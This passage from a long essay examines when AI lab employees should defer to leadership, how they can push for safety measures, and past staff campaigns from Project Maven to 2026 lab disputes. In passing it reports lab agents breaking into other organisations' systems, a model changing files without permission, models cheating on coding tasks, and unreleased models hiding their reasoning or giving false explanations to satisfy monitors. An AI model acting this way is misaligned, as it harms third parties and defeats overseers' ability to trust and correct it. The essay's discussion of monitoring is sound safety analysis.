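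By the same arithmetic, if each of the 101 has a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. So agreement among a large majority of researchers may be strong evidence about whether monitoring works but poor evidence about how a competitor would respond to a delay.

The theorem also assumes that people make their mistakes independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose all 101 have read the same test report, which is right 80% of the time. Each reader has a 70% chance of being right when the report is right, but only a 20% chance when it is misleading. Overall, each reader is still right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the majority is almost always wrong when the report is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding another thousand readers wouldn't help.

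A shared culture can do the same. A lab's safety team may have hired people partly because they worry about the same dangers, and these people may read the same essays and go to the same parties. If the culture exaggerates or overlooks a danger, most of them probably will too. Complete independence would be a poor goal, though, because people become better informed by reading the same evidence and talking about it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence.

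Staff can make their judgements more informed and independent by reading the evidence and writing down their answers before they discuss it. A petition headed by a famous researcher's name makes judgements less independent, since later signatories may be trusting that researcher. Also, if 101 of 300 employees sign, the other 199 may disagree, or may agree but be afraid to say so. An anonymous poll of all 300 would be better evidence of what staff think, and harder for leadership to dismiss as the work of a vocal minority.

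### Where delegation goes wrong

Employees can most safely leave a judgement to leadership when a mistake would hurt leadership about as much as everyone else. If thieves steal a model's weights, both the company and the public suffer, so leadership has a business reason to prevent it. Delaying a launch, by contrast, costs the company money, while the people it protects may mostly be outsiders. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is wary of plans that rely on it to do the right thing at great cost to its business. He thinks the company may at some point need to drop out of the race to build more powerful AI, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

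Leadership can also be right more often than an employee but make worse mistakes. Suppose leadership gets 95 out of 100 decisions right and a researcher would have got 90 right. If one of leadership's five mistakes was to publish model weights, which can't be taken back, and the researcher's ten would all have been needless delays of a week, following leadership was the worse choice. Employees can't know in advance which decisions will go wrong, but they can often tell which would be impossible to reverse. They can judge those themselves and leave the rest to leadership. The same caution applies to irreversible actions of their own, such as leaking information.

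If everyone defers to the chief executive, the company loses the benefit of having many people think about a problem. Suppose the chief executive is right 70% of the time, and 11 senior staff are each right 60% of the time. If the 11 judge independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If they all adopt the chief executive's opinion, the company is right only 70% of the time. It can get worse, because staff may assume a confident chief executive knows the answer, and the chief executive may then take their silence for agreement. Staff can avoid this by complying with a decision while still telling leadership that they think it is wrong.

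Leaders can also mislead people without meaning to. Suppose an executive knows five good reasons to launch and five good reasons to wait. At a staff meeting she describes four reasons to launch and one reason to wait, because those are the ones she remembers after making the decision. Everything she says is true, but staff who trust her honesty completely will still come away thinking the choice was easy.

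Carlsmith had heard concerns like these about Anthropic, including groupthink and overconfidence about how far the company would put safety before business, with leadership playing an important part. He found them hard to assess from outside and planned to see what he thought once he was there. But an employee who investigates a company's culture from inside also absorbs it. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views about AI.

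### How an employee can check

| Delegation is reasonable when | A way to check |
|---|---|
| Leadership judges this kind of question better than the employee does | Write down a prediction before leadership decides, and compare the two a year later |
| Leadership's incentives favour the right decision, or it has resisted them when they didn't | Look for decisions in which caution cost the company a lot of money and leadership chose it anyway |
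| Someone would notice a mistake in time to reverse it | Ask who would notice, how soon, and what they could do about it |
| Objections reach the people who decide | Ask a decision-maker to explain the best objection, then ask the person who raised it whether that was right |
| Staff hear both sides of the argument | Ask someone who lost the argument what leadership's account left out |

Leadership may pass these checks on security and fail them on launch dates, so an employee has to run the checks separately for each class of question. The employee can also examine a few decisions closely. The researcher with 150 decisions a year could pick three at random and spend two days on each, but finding three good decisions would prove little, because there would be about a 50% chance of that even if one decision in five was bad. With ten decisions the chance falls to about 11%, but checking them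 would take 20 days. Ten colleagues who trust each other could check one each.

It also helps to decide in advance what to do if leadership fails. One Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has described writing down commitments before starting, and adding more when the company introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some require resigning if a particular event happens, while others leave room for judgement. The employee would leave if Anthropic seriously or deliberately broke the policy or misled the public about it, or if it abolished the Trust without a good replacement. The employee also promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

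When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing as he wanted. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably afford both to leave and to see Anthropic's shares lose value.

People who set such conditions before they start don't yet have friends at the company or shares to lose, and they haven't heard leadership's explanation for whatever goes wrong. A firm line protects best against being persuaded to abandon it later, but it may force someone to leave when staying would do more good. A flexible line avoids this, but the employee may keep finding reasons why it hasn't been crossed.

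Conditions that refer to company rules have another weakness, because the company can change the rules. An employee who would resign if Anthropic broke its safety policy has no reason to resign if the company first rewrites the policy by the proper procedure. A promise to leave if the Trust is abolished also wouldn't cover a Trust that survives but has little influence. Carlsmith thinks that a company's ability to rewrite its policies shows the limits of relying on voluntary policies for safety. A better condition names the danger that the rule was supposed to prevent. For example, a researcher could decide to stop deferring on launches if the company releases a model after its own testers report that monitoring misses most serious cases.

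That researcher doesn't have to resign straight away. They could first examine every launch themselves, then make a formal complaint, and leave only if the company does it again. Giving a friend outside the company a copy of the conditions will make it harder for the researcher to weaken them later without anyone noticing.

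## What can argument, official channels and public statements achieve?

A researcher who decides not to defer to leadership on a launch still has to change somebody's mind. The gentlest way is to persuade colleagues without complaints or threats, and two Google DeepMind safety team leads have explained how they do this.

### Persuading a busy company

Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI tend to see the labs as adversaries, and would do better to see them as apathetic. He thinks some people at Google DeepMind do care, since the company pays for a safety team that it doesn't need to have. But many changes would make its models safer, the company can make only a few at a time, and everyone is busy. An employee would need some power over a hostile leadership, but with an apathetic one it helps more to make agreeing easy. Shah therefore advises employees to bring an exact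 plan that harms none of the model's other requirements.

If the researcher whose model changes files without permission tells an executive only that the model isn't safe, the executive has to work out what to do. The researcher could instead propose that the model need the user's permission to write outside the project folder. If the researcher also brought the code for this change and a test in which it interrupted 12 of 10,000 ordinary tasks, an executive could approve it the same afternoon.

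Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies how models work internally, came to a similar view. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he used to think of a company as an efficient market, where somebody would already have introduced any safety measure that made money and nobody would allow one that didn't. He now thinks this is badly mistaken, because companies rarely employ anyone just to look across the whole organisation for missed improvements. Machine-learning engineers also tend to fix the problems they can see today and distrust predictions about later ones. So many measures that nobody would mind will take years or never happen unless a safety team carries them out.

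According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a model want to know whether a measure works, how it affects performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to build in. Academic researchers often forget the effect on performance. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and misbehaves in 2,000 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones will stop 1,800 bad tasks and about 10,000 good ones, and the company will probably switch it off. If researchers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the monitor will stop only about 1,000 good tasks, and the company will be much more likely to keep it.

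A safety measure is harder to build in when it affects more teams. One that alters the calculations inside a model may need very little computing power, but it changes code that many teams share, and each team has to check that its own work won't break. A separate program that only reads the model's output meets less resistance. Nanda also looks for colleagues who want the same tool for other reasons. For example, a team that wants to stop models cheating on coding tasks may help build a monitor of the model's written reasoning. Once that monitor is in use, adding a check for deception is much easier than starting a new monitor. Handing over finished code also helps, because a busy engineer then doesn't have to write it.

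Safety frameworks can create urgency that a busy company otherwise lacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, the company had already said it would have protections ready by the time a model reached a later threshold, so people suddenly wanted to work on them. Nanda calls such situations "managed crises". He would like safety teams to prepare fixes before a crisis arrives, since fixes rushed to unblock a launch tend to be shallower.

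Some decisions are too large to settle with a code change, and influencing them takes someone whom senior people trust. Nanda recommends becoming a technical adviser whom they don't see as ideological, and credits Shah with having much influence this way. The adviser has to say when a scare story is unfounded, or executives won't listen when something really is worrying. This takes a lot of time away from research, and most of the people who make Google DeepMind safer don't do it. Instead, they give a few senior colleagues evidence and working tools, and reduce the cost of safety measures.

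According to the interviewer's summary, Beth Barnes, founder of the AI-testing organisation METR, is more pessimistic. She thinks many technical people join labs hoping to influence management, then spend their days on research and never learn to build agreement among executives. Nanda sees some truth in this, and says that joining a lab out of concern for safety is much less useful without a plan.

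Arguments may also persuade people less than experience does. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. As Shah remembers it, all but one named an advance in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. A researcher who shows an executive the model deleting a file may therefore be more persuasive than one who writes an excellent memo about why models might do so.

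Nearly all of this is Shah's and Nanda's testimony about methods that worked for them. Employees who tried the same methods and failed are less likely to run teams or give interviews about it.

### The official routes

An employee who can't persuade the people nearby can take the objection to whoever has the formal job of hearing it.

| Lab | Where an objection can go | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
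| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | The group can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger protections; leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees |
| Anthropic | Staff comments on a risk report, or an anonymous report of a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate; staff comments also reach the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
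| Google DeepMind | A manager, who can take it one level higher | The safety team makes a recommendation; Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it |

At all three labs, the usual route ends with an executive who is free to go ahead.

Before Shah's interview, listeners most often asked whether his team has a veto. He objected that the question assumes the team and the company are enemies. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well. This works if bad decisions come from ignorance, as they partly did before the Challenger launch. It works less well on an executive who has read the results and thinks a competitor matters more. A veto would have problems too, because the company would choose who held it and might choose someone unlikely to use it.

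Some evidence suggests that official routes can stop a launch. Before every launch, Google DeepMind tests whether the model will do things like help write a suicide note or incite violence, and Shah says the company won't release a model if the results are bad enough. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after staff reportedly raised concerns. In both cases, leadership could compare a result with a standard it had already accepted. The researcher with two weeks until launch should therefore look for a test that leadership has agreed to and the model fails, because that makes a much stronger case than saying "I think we should wait."

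Internal objections matter more when outsiders can't check the company's work. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that its safety report left out inconvenient details. The report gave no numbers for a test that was central to Google's conclusion that the model stayed below a dangerous level of hacking ability. Shah replied that the test was still under construction but good enough for that conclusion, and that the report mainly exists to record a formal decision that the model is safe to release. Limiting the report to that purpose may be a fair use of a busy team's time, but only people with access to the results can judge whether the decision was sound, and most of them work for Google.

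Many employees may not know where to take such a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people inside AI companies who want to report dangers, surveyed staff at frontier labs and found that most didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. The organisation has an interest in showing that existing arrangements are poor, but a manager can easily test its finding by asking ten people on a team where they would report a breach of the safety framework. Labs could also publish how many reports they receive each year and how many led to changes.

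### Why launch dates are harder to move

A fairly junior manager can approve blocking the model from writing outside its folder, which might take two engineers a week. Postponing the launch by a month would lose the company a month's sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, so that decision will go to top executives. As Nanda pointed out, more important and more disputed decisions in a large company go to more senior people. Those people have less time and more interests to balance.

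Nanda's method also depends on finding something that both sides want. Employees and executives can often agree on a monitor that makes the product more reliable, but if they disagree about whether to build the next model, there may be no common ground. Argument and official channels therefore seem best for winning specific measures that require little from the company. They can delay a launch when a model fails an accepted test, but they probably rarely change a company's strategy. This judgement rests on a handful of accounts, and quiet successes are hard to see from outside, since an executive who postpones a launch after a private talk may give the public another reason.

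An employee who is good at getting small safety measures adopted can also make large ones, such as delaying a launch, less likely. If the employee fixes each fault just in time, every launch goes ahead on schedule and leadership never has to decide whether to wait. The launches are still safer than they would have been, but the employee learns little about how leadership would treat a fault that nobody can fix.

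### What job candidates can ask for

*Potential employees have a unique lever*, an anonymous essay by an employee of one of the labs, recommends that candidates ask for changes after receiving an offer and before accepting it, because a lab listens to people differently while it is trying to hire them. Candidates might ask for a larger safety team, a published plan for making future models safe, independent audits or a board with real power. The essay suggests that they keep a friendly tone, saying that they are excited about the job and that a few changes would make the decision easy.

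Candidates who turn down a lab's offer should tell the recruiter why. The recruiter has to explain the failure to a manager, and a reason that keeps coming up may reach someone who can act on it. So 30 candidates who all ask for outside audits will probably achieve more than 30 who each ask for something different. Candidates who accept can publicly praise what the lab does well, which shows other employers what attracts good people.

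The author has seen candidates win concessions and has heard recruiters say that candidates' safety requests affect strategy, but names no lab and no concession. In one documented case, Joe Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance on what he could publish, though this changed his own working conditions and not the company's safety practices. The author has never heard of a lab withdrawing an offer over a safety request but can't promise it won't happen. The advice doesn't apply to interviews, when the lab hasn't yet decided it wants the candidate.

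If safety-minded candidates become known for making demands, labs may prefer people who don't. According to the essay, labs can't easily avoid hiring worried researchers, because those who take advanced AI most seriously also tend to worry about it, though this may not last. Candidates also have less leverage once they sign, so it makes sense to ask for something the lab can do before then, since a promise to expand the safety team next year is easy to forget.

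### Should safety researchers publicly call for a stop?

In 2025, people worried about extinction from AI argued over what they could expect of friends who worked at labs. Some of these friends privately thought the race to build ever more capable AI was reckless and an international ban would be better. Critics outside the labs wanted them to say so publicly while keeping their jobs, and wanted influential employees to get their labs to promise not to punish anyone who did. These critics also said that people who joined a lab and stayed silent deserved suspicion.

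The case for speaking publicly rests mainly on coordination. A government considering a treaty will want to know whether the experts would support one. If nobody at the labs says they would, politicians may conclude that the danger is exaggerated or that the experts have it under control. Researchers may each be waiting for others to speak first, which would make a view many of them hold look like that of a few cranks. Safety researchers have an additional reason to speak, because their presence makes a lab look responsible and they can correct that impression if it is false.

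The critics added that asking for a rule that binds every company is in one way more loyal than asking one's own company to slow down alone, because such a rule wouldn't give a rival the lead. They also feared that employees who keep quiet would slowly come to agree with the people around them. Nanda, who opposed the critics' demand, has said that he has to make an active effort to hold a very different view from his colleagues.

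He opposed it partly because he disagreed with the policy. He thought governments were very unlikely to agree to a ban and would probably carry it out badly, and that some less drastic plan might work. He also expected a public call to reduce his influence. A call that nobody noticed would achieve nothing, and one that drew attention might lead executives to see safety researchers as troublemakers and listen to them less. He thought a lab would probably respond to a single remark by no longer letting the person speak to journalists, rather than by firing them. To change opinion inside a lab, he preferred a well-argued internal memo or the most convincing examples of AI behaving dangerously.

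One critic answered that a researcher could mention in passing, before a technical interview, that the world would be better off stopping. The critic argued that if a company banned even that, it was using its safety researchers to look good, and they should consider leaving. Nanda thought the critic was reading too much into a press office's caution. The people who approve interviews aren't the people who decide how to train a model, so a strict media policy is weak evidence about whether executives will listen to safety concerns.

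Others objected to the timing. One participant who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause now thought a pause would be premature. They thought it would probably be short and would do more good later, when there is better evidence of danger and AI can help with safety research. Some lab staff kept quiet about a ban because they didn't want one. One OpenAI employee thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, was glad to be speeding up the technology, and would support a ban only on dangerous kinds of superintelligence.

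A researcher's silence can mean disagreement, fear or a plan to use influence elsewhere, and outsiders can't tell which. For those who do want a stop, the choice of whether to speak depends on how much influence they have. A researcher whom executives consult every week may lose valuable influence by speaking, while one they have never consulted loses much less, though speaking may also harm colleagues on the same team.

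Several employees spoke up during the dispute. An OpenAI researcher said that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and a colleague who opposed a ban defended the researcher's freedom to say so. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought a worldwide halt lasting decades would probably be better than the present course. This employee often said such things at work and noticed few social consequences, but didn't expect the same at other labs. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly that, in hindsight, often had no concrete basis. These accounts suggest that some employees overestimate the danger, but the people with the most to fear were the least likely to describe their experience.

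### The Palisade interviews

By September 2026, lab employees were speaking more openly. In 2025, Nanda had doubted that even 50 would call for a complete stop. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 had signed a statement on the pace of development, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). However, wanting to control the pace is a milder position than wanting to stop.

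In September, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

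Nanda gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In 2025 he had refused on principle to name a number in public, arguing that people give too much weight to a prominent person's guess and that skill at studying models doesn't make anyone good at forecasting. He was still working at Google DeepMind when he gave the figure, and he told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, had left the company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

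The interviewees are also not a representative sample. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. SMARTmania compared them with a larger survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 10% and the average was 18%. That survey had 1,489 respondents, about a tenth of the people contacted. Neither source is enough to establish what a typical lab employee thinks, but together they make it hard to claim that only outsiders are worried.

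Any shift in opinion after the interviews is also hard to attribute to them, because they came out after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, after Jacob Coxon's public resignation, and in the same month as Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Leaders who already say that AI is dangerous don't learn much from hearing an employee agree. Irving gave them a more specific claim to answer when he told Reuters that labs exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement, and that any one of them could simply stop.

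## When has collective staff pressure changed a company's decision?

An executive who turned down one researcher may reconsider when several thousand employees ask for the same thing. But executives also respond to newspaper revelations and customer complaints, so a concession that follows a staff letter isn't always a result of it. To judge the effect of staff pressure, it helps to know what leadership wanted before the staff acted, who else was pushing, and whether the change lasted after people stopped paying attention.

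### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage with software, a task analysts had been doing by eye. Google took a contract to help. Many of its employees learned of this in early 2018 and wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by early April, when The New York Times reported on the letter, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May, about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned.

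Google had said that the software only flagged images for people to review, and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, had assured staff that it wouldn't fly drones or launch weapons. Staff replied in their letter that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks.

On 1 June, Greene told employees that Google would let the contract lapse in 2019. According to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives rarely admit so plainly that pressure worked, though the backlash also came from the press and from hundreds of academics who had signed their own letter. The immediate loss was small, since Greene had put the contract at $9 million, but internal emails obtained by reporters showed that people at Google had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

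A week later Pichai published the company's AI Principles, which said Google wouldn't build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. This was narrower than the policy the letter had asked for, because Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the Principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, which might have kept it from winning anyway.

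The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. The letter therefore achieved its purpose if that was to keep Google out of drone warfare, but not if it was to keep AI out altogether.

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, less than seven years after making it. Nobody outside leadership had the power to keep it in place. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were also working with the US military, so keeping the pledge would have put Google at a greater disadvantage than in 2018. Staff may also have had less leverage, since Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023.

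### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

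The pressure came from Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, from other former employees who gave documents to Vox, and from current staff who could expect the same papers when they left. There was no petition. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

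Accounts differ about what leadership had known. Sam Altman said he hadn't been aware of the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since a chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause, but he was responsible for knowing. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the company had caught the problem about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI knew about the provision for about a month but fixed it only after the public found out, and then within days.

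Publicity therefore probably mattered at least as much as the employees' feelings. Two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned the same week, and the company badly needed to stop the bad news. It may also have feared regulators, because US securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting violations. And OpenAI gave up very little if, as Altman said, it had never used the clause. The change will be hard to undo, because every departing employee reads the exit papers and could show them to a reporter if the clause returned.

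In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, tried to make this an industry-wide rule. They asked companies not to make agreements that ban criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism", as The Hill reported. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Agreeing to protect employees who went public would have been a much larger concession than dropping a clause, because it would have let them reveal confidential information on their own judgement.

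Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, although it had never tied these bans to vested equity. He said Anthropic had dropped such terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He was replying to a complaint on a public forum, shortly after a scandal at OpenAI over the same issue.

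### The military contracts of 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other contractors.

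Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers argued that the government was using each company's fear that the other would give in, which could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. By signing together, they hoped to remove that uncertainty.

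The employees had asked OpenAI to refuse, but it agreed to a contract and later made the terms stricter. Altman had told staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, and within hours of the order against Anthropic he announced a contract that he said respected them. Critics noted that it allowed all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law to prevent abuses. A few days later OpenAI added wording that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed. Staff had pressed for this change, but so had many ChatGPT users, some of whom were deleting the app in protest.

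Google employees won less in April, when more than 600 of them asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't see how the military used its models on a secret network, so only refusing the work could ensure the models weren't misused. Google signed a classified contract at about the same time. According to The Information, the contract allowed any lawful government purpose and stated that Google's models weren't intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But it gave Google no veto over how the government used them. In 2018, a letter with several times as many signatures had led Google to drop a much smaller contract.

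The original refusal was Amodei's own position, so Anthropic's staff did not need to press for it. They had more influence on what followed. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An executive whose best people may leave over a bad deal has less room to compromise, and can cite that risk to the other side as a reason for not giving way.

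### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It said that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures.

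The signatories asked nothing of their employers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei signed, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its wording. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. A letter that leadership helps to write and then signs can't count as pressure on leadership, because it contains no demand that leadership could refuse.

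A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day had 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a slightly later count that divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. This gave rough shares of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. Support was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. Anthropic may hire people who worry more, or signing may have been easier there.

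The wording was loose enough for people who disagreed with each other to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed said they weren't in favour of stopping at all. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" would make the public think of hacking while signatories thought of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the statement was vague on purpose, but thought this was right because a blunter one would have attracted fewer and less important signatories. He was probably right that fewer people would have signed. But the vagueness also meant that nobody could cite the 1,134 signatures as support for any particular policy, or for slowing down now.

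Anthropic did mention the statement when it explained some temporary pauses in its training that summer. According to Fortune (2026), it wrote that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed, and that it would soon say how it meant to contribute. But the pauses had another obvious cause, because AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that such pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions".

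In the months that followed, the government did little of what the signatories had asked for. It signed a voluntary accord with the labs in September. By the start of December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### The demands of the autumn

In September, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, workers at several labs urged top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. The July statement had avoided making this request. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, offered to help employees "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage there.

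Leaders agreed with much of this in principle. Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Because this offer depended on what rivals did, it did not by itself commit OpenAI to anything. Amodei published an essay that Saturday saying that companies had to improve their models more slowly. But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, feared falling behind Chinese competitors, and worried that an agreement between them to slow down might break competition law.

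Staff seem to have had more success with narrower political questions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill requiring independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson said its policy positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the labs said executives had come to expect some regulation and wanted to shape it. All three factors may have contributed. The dropped donation is the best evidence for the employees' account, because researchers had attacked that group by name and Brockman could have kept giving while OpenAI backed both bills.

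OpenAI would accept only limited dissent. Curi reported that the company fired three employees that week, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

On 24 November the news site Axios reported a deeper split at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Wright (2026) recounted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that employees worried the most powerful unreleased models were too dangerous ever to release, and that some suspected leadership cared too much about winning the race. In tests, some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given false explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

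The employees didn't agree among themselves either. Some wanted all new training to stop and others believed the problem could be fixed, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They also discussed whether to keep future models for internal use only. Two dozen anonymous sources, from companies with perhaps 16,000 employees between them, can establish that the dispute existed but not how many people were on each side. An anonymous poll of all staff would have shown that.

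Neither company accepted the demand to stop in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported. Anthropic's first point is relevant to the employees' demand because if a model can deceive its monitors, it can do so while writing the company's own code. Holding back its release would then protect customers but not the lab.

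### What the companies did

Six days later Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that it needed better alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also pushed back the release of a new model, and Amodei said the company might extend the training delay if it was still unsatisfied, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

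The November report can't have caused this decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, pointed out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The filing said the company had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. The September demands came earlier and may have contributed, as may the summer's break-ins, the prospect of new laws, or the views of leaders who were already worried. Amodei said the company had acted proactively, and the order of events doesn't contradict him.

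Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had moved. The author believed it had, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Employees on the pretraining team, however, would know when the run was supposed to start and how the extra weeks were spent, and could notice if the security work ran late and training began anyway.

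Amodei announced another restriction that staff could monitor. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable, although the company may use the model for safety and security work. The company decides which category a project belongs to. An employee could check whether people follow the 14-day rule but might have trouble proving that a project labelled as safety research was really meant to make the next model more capable.

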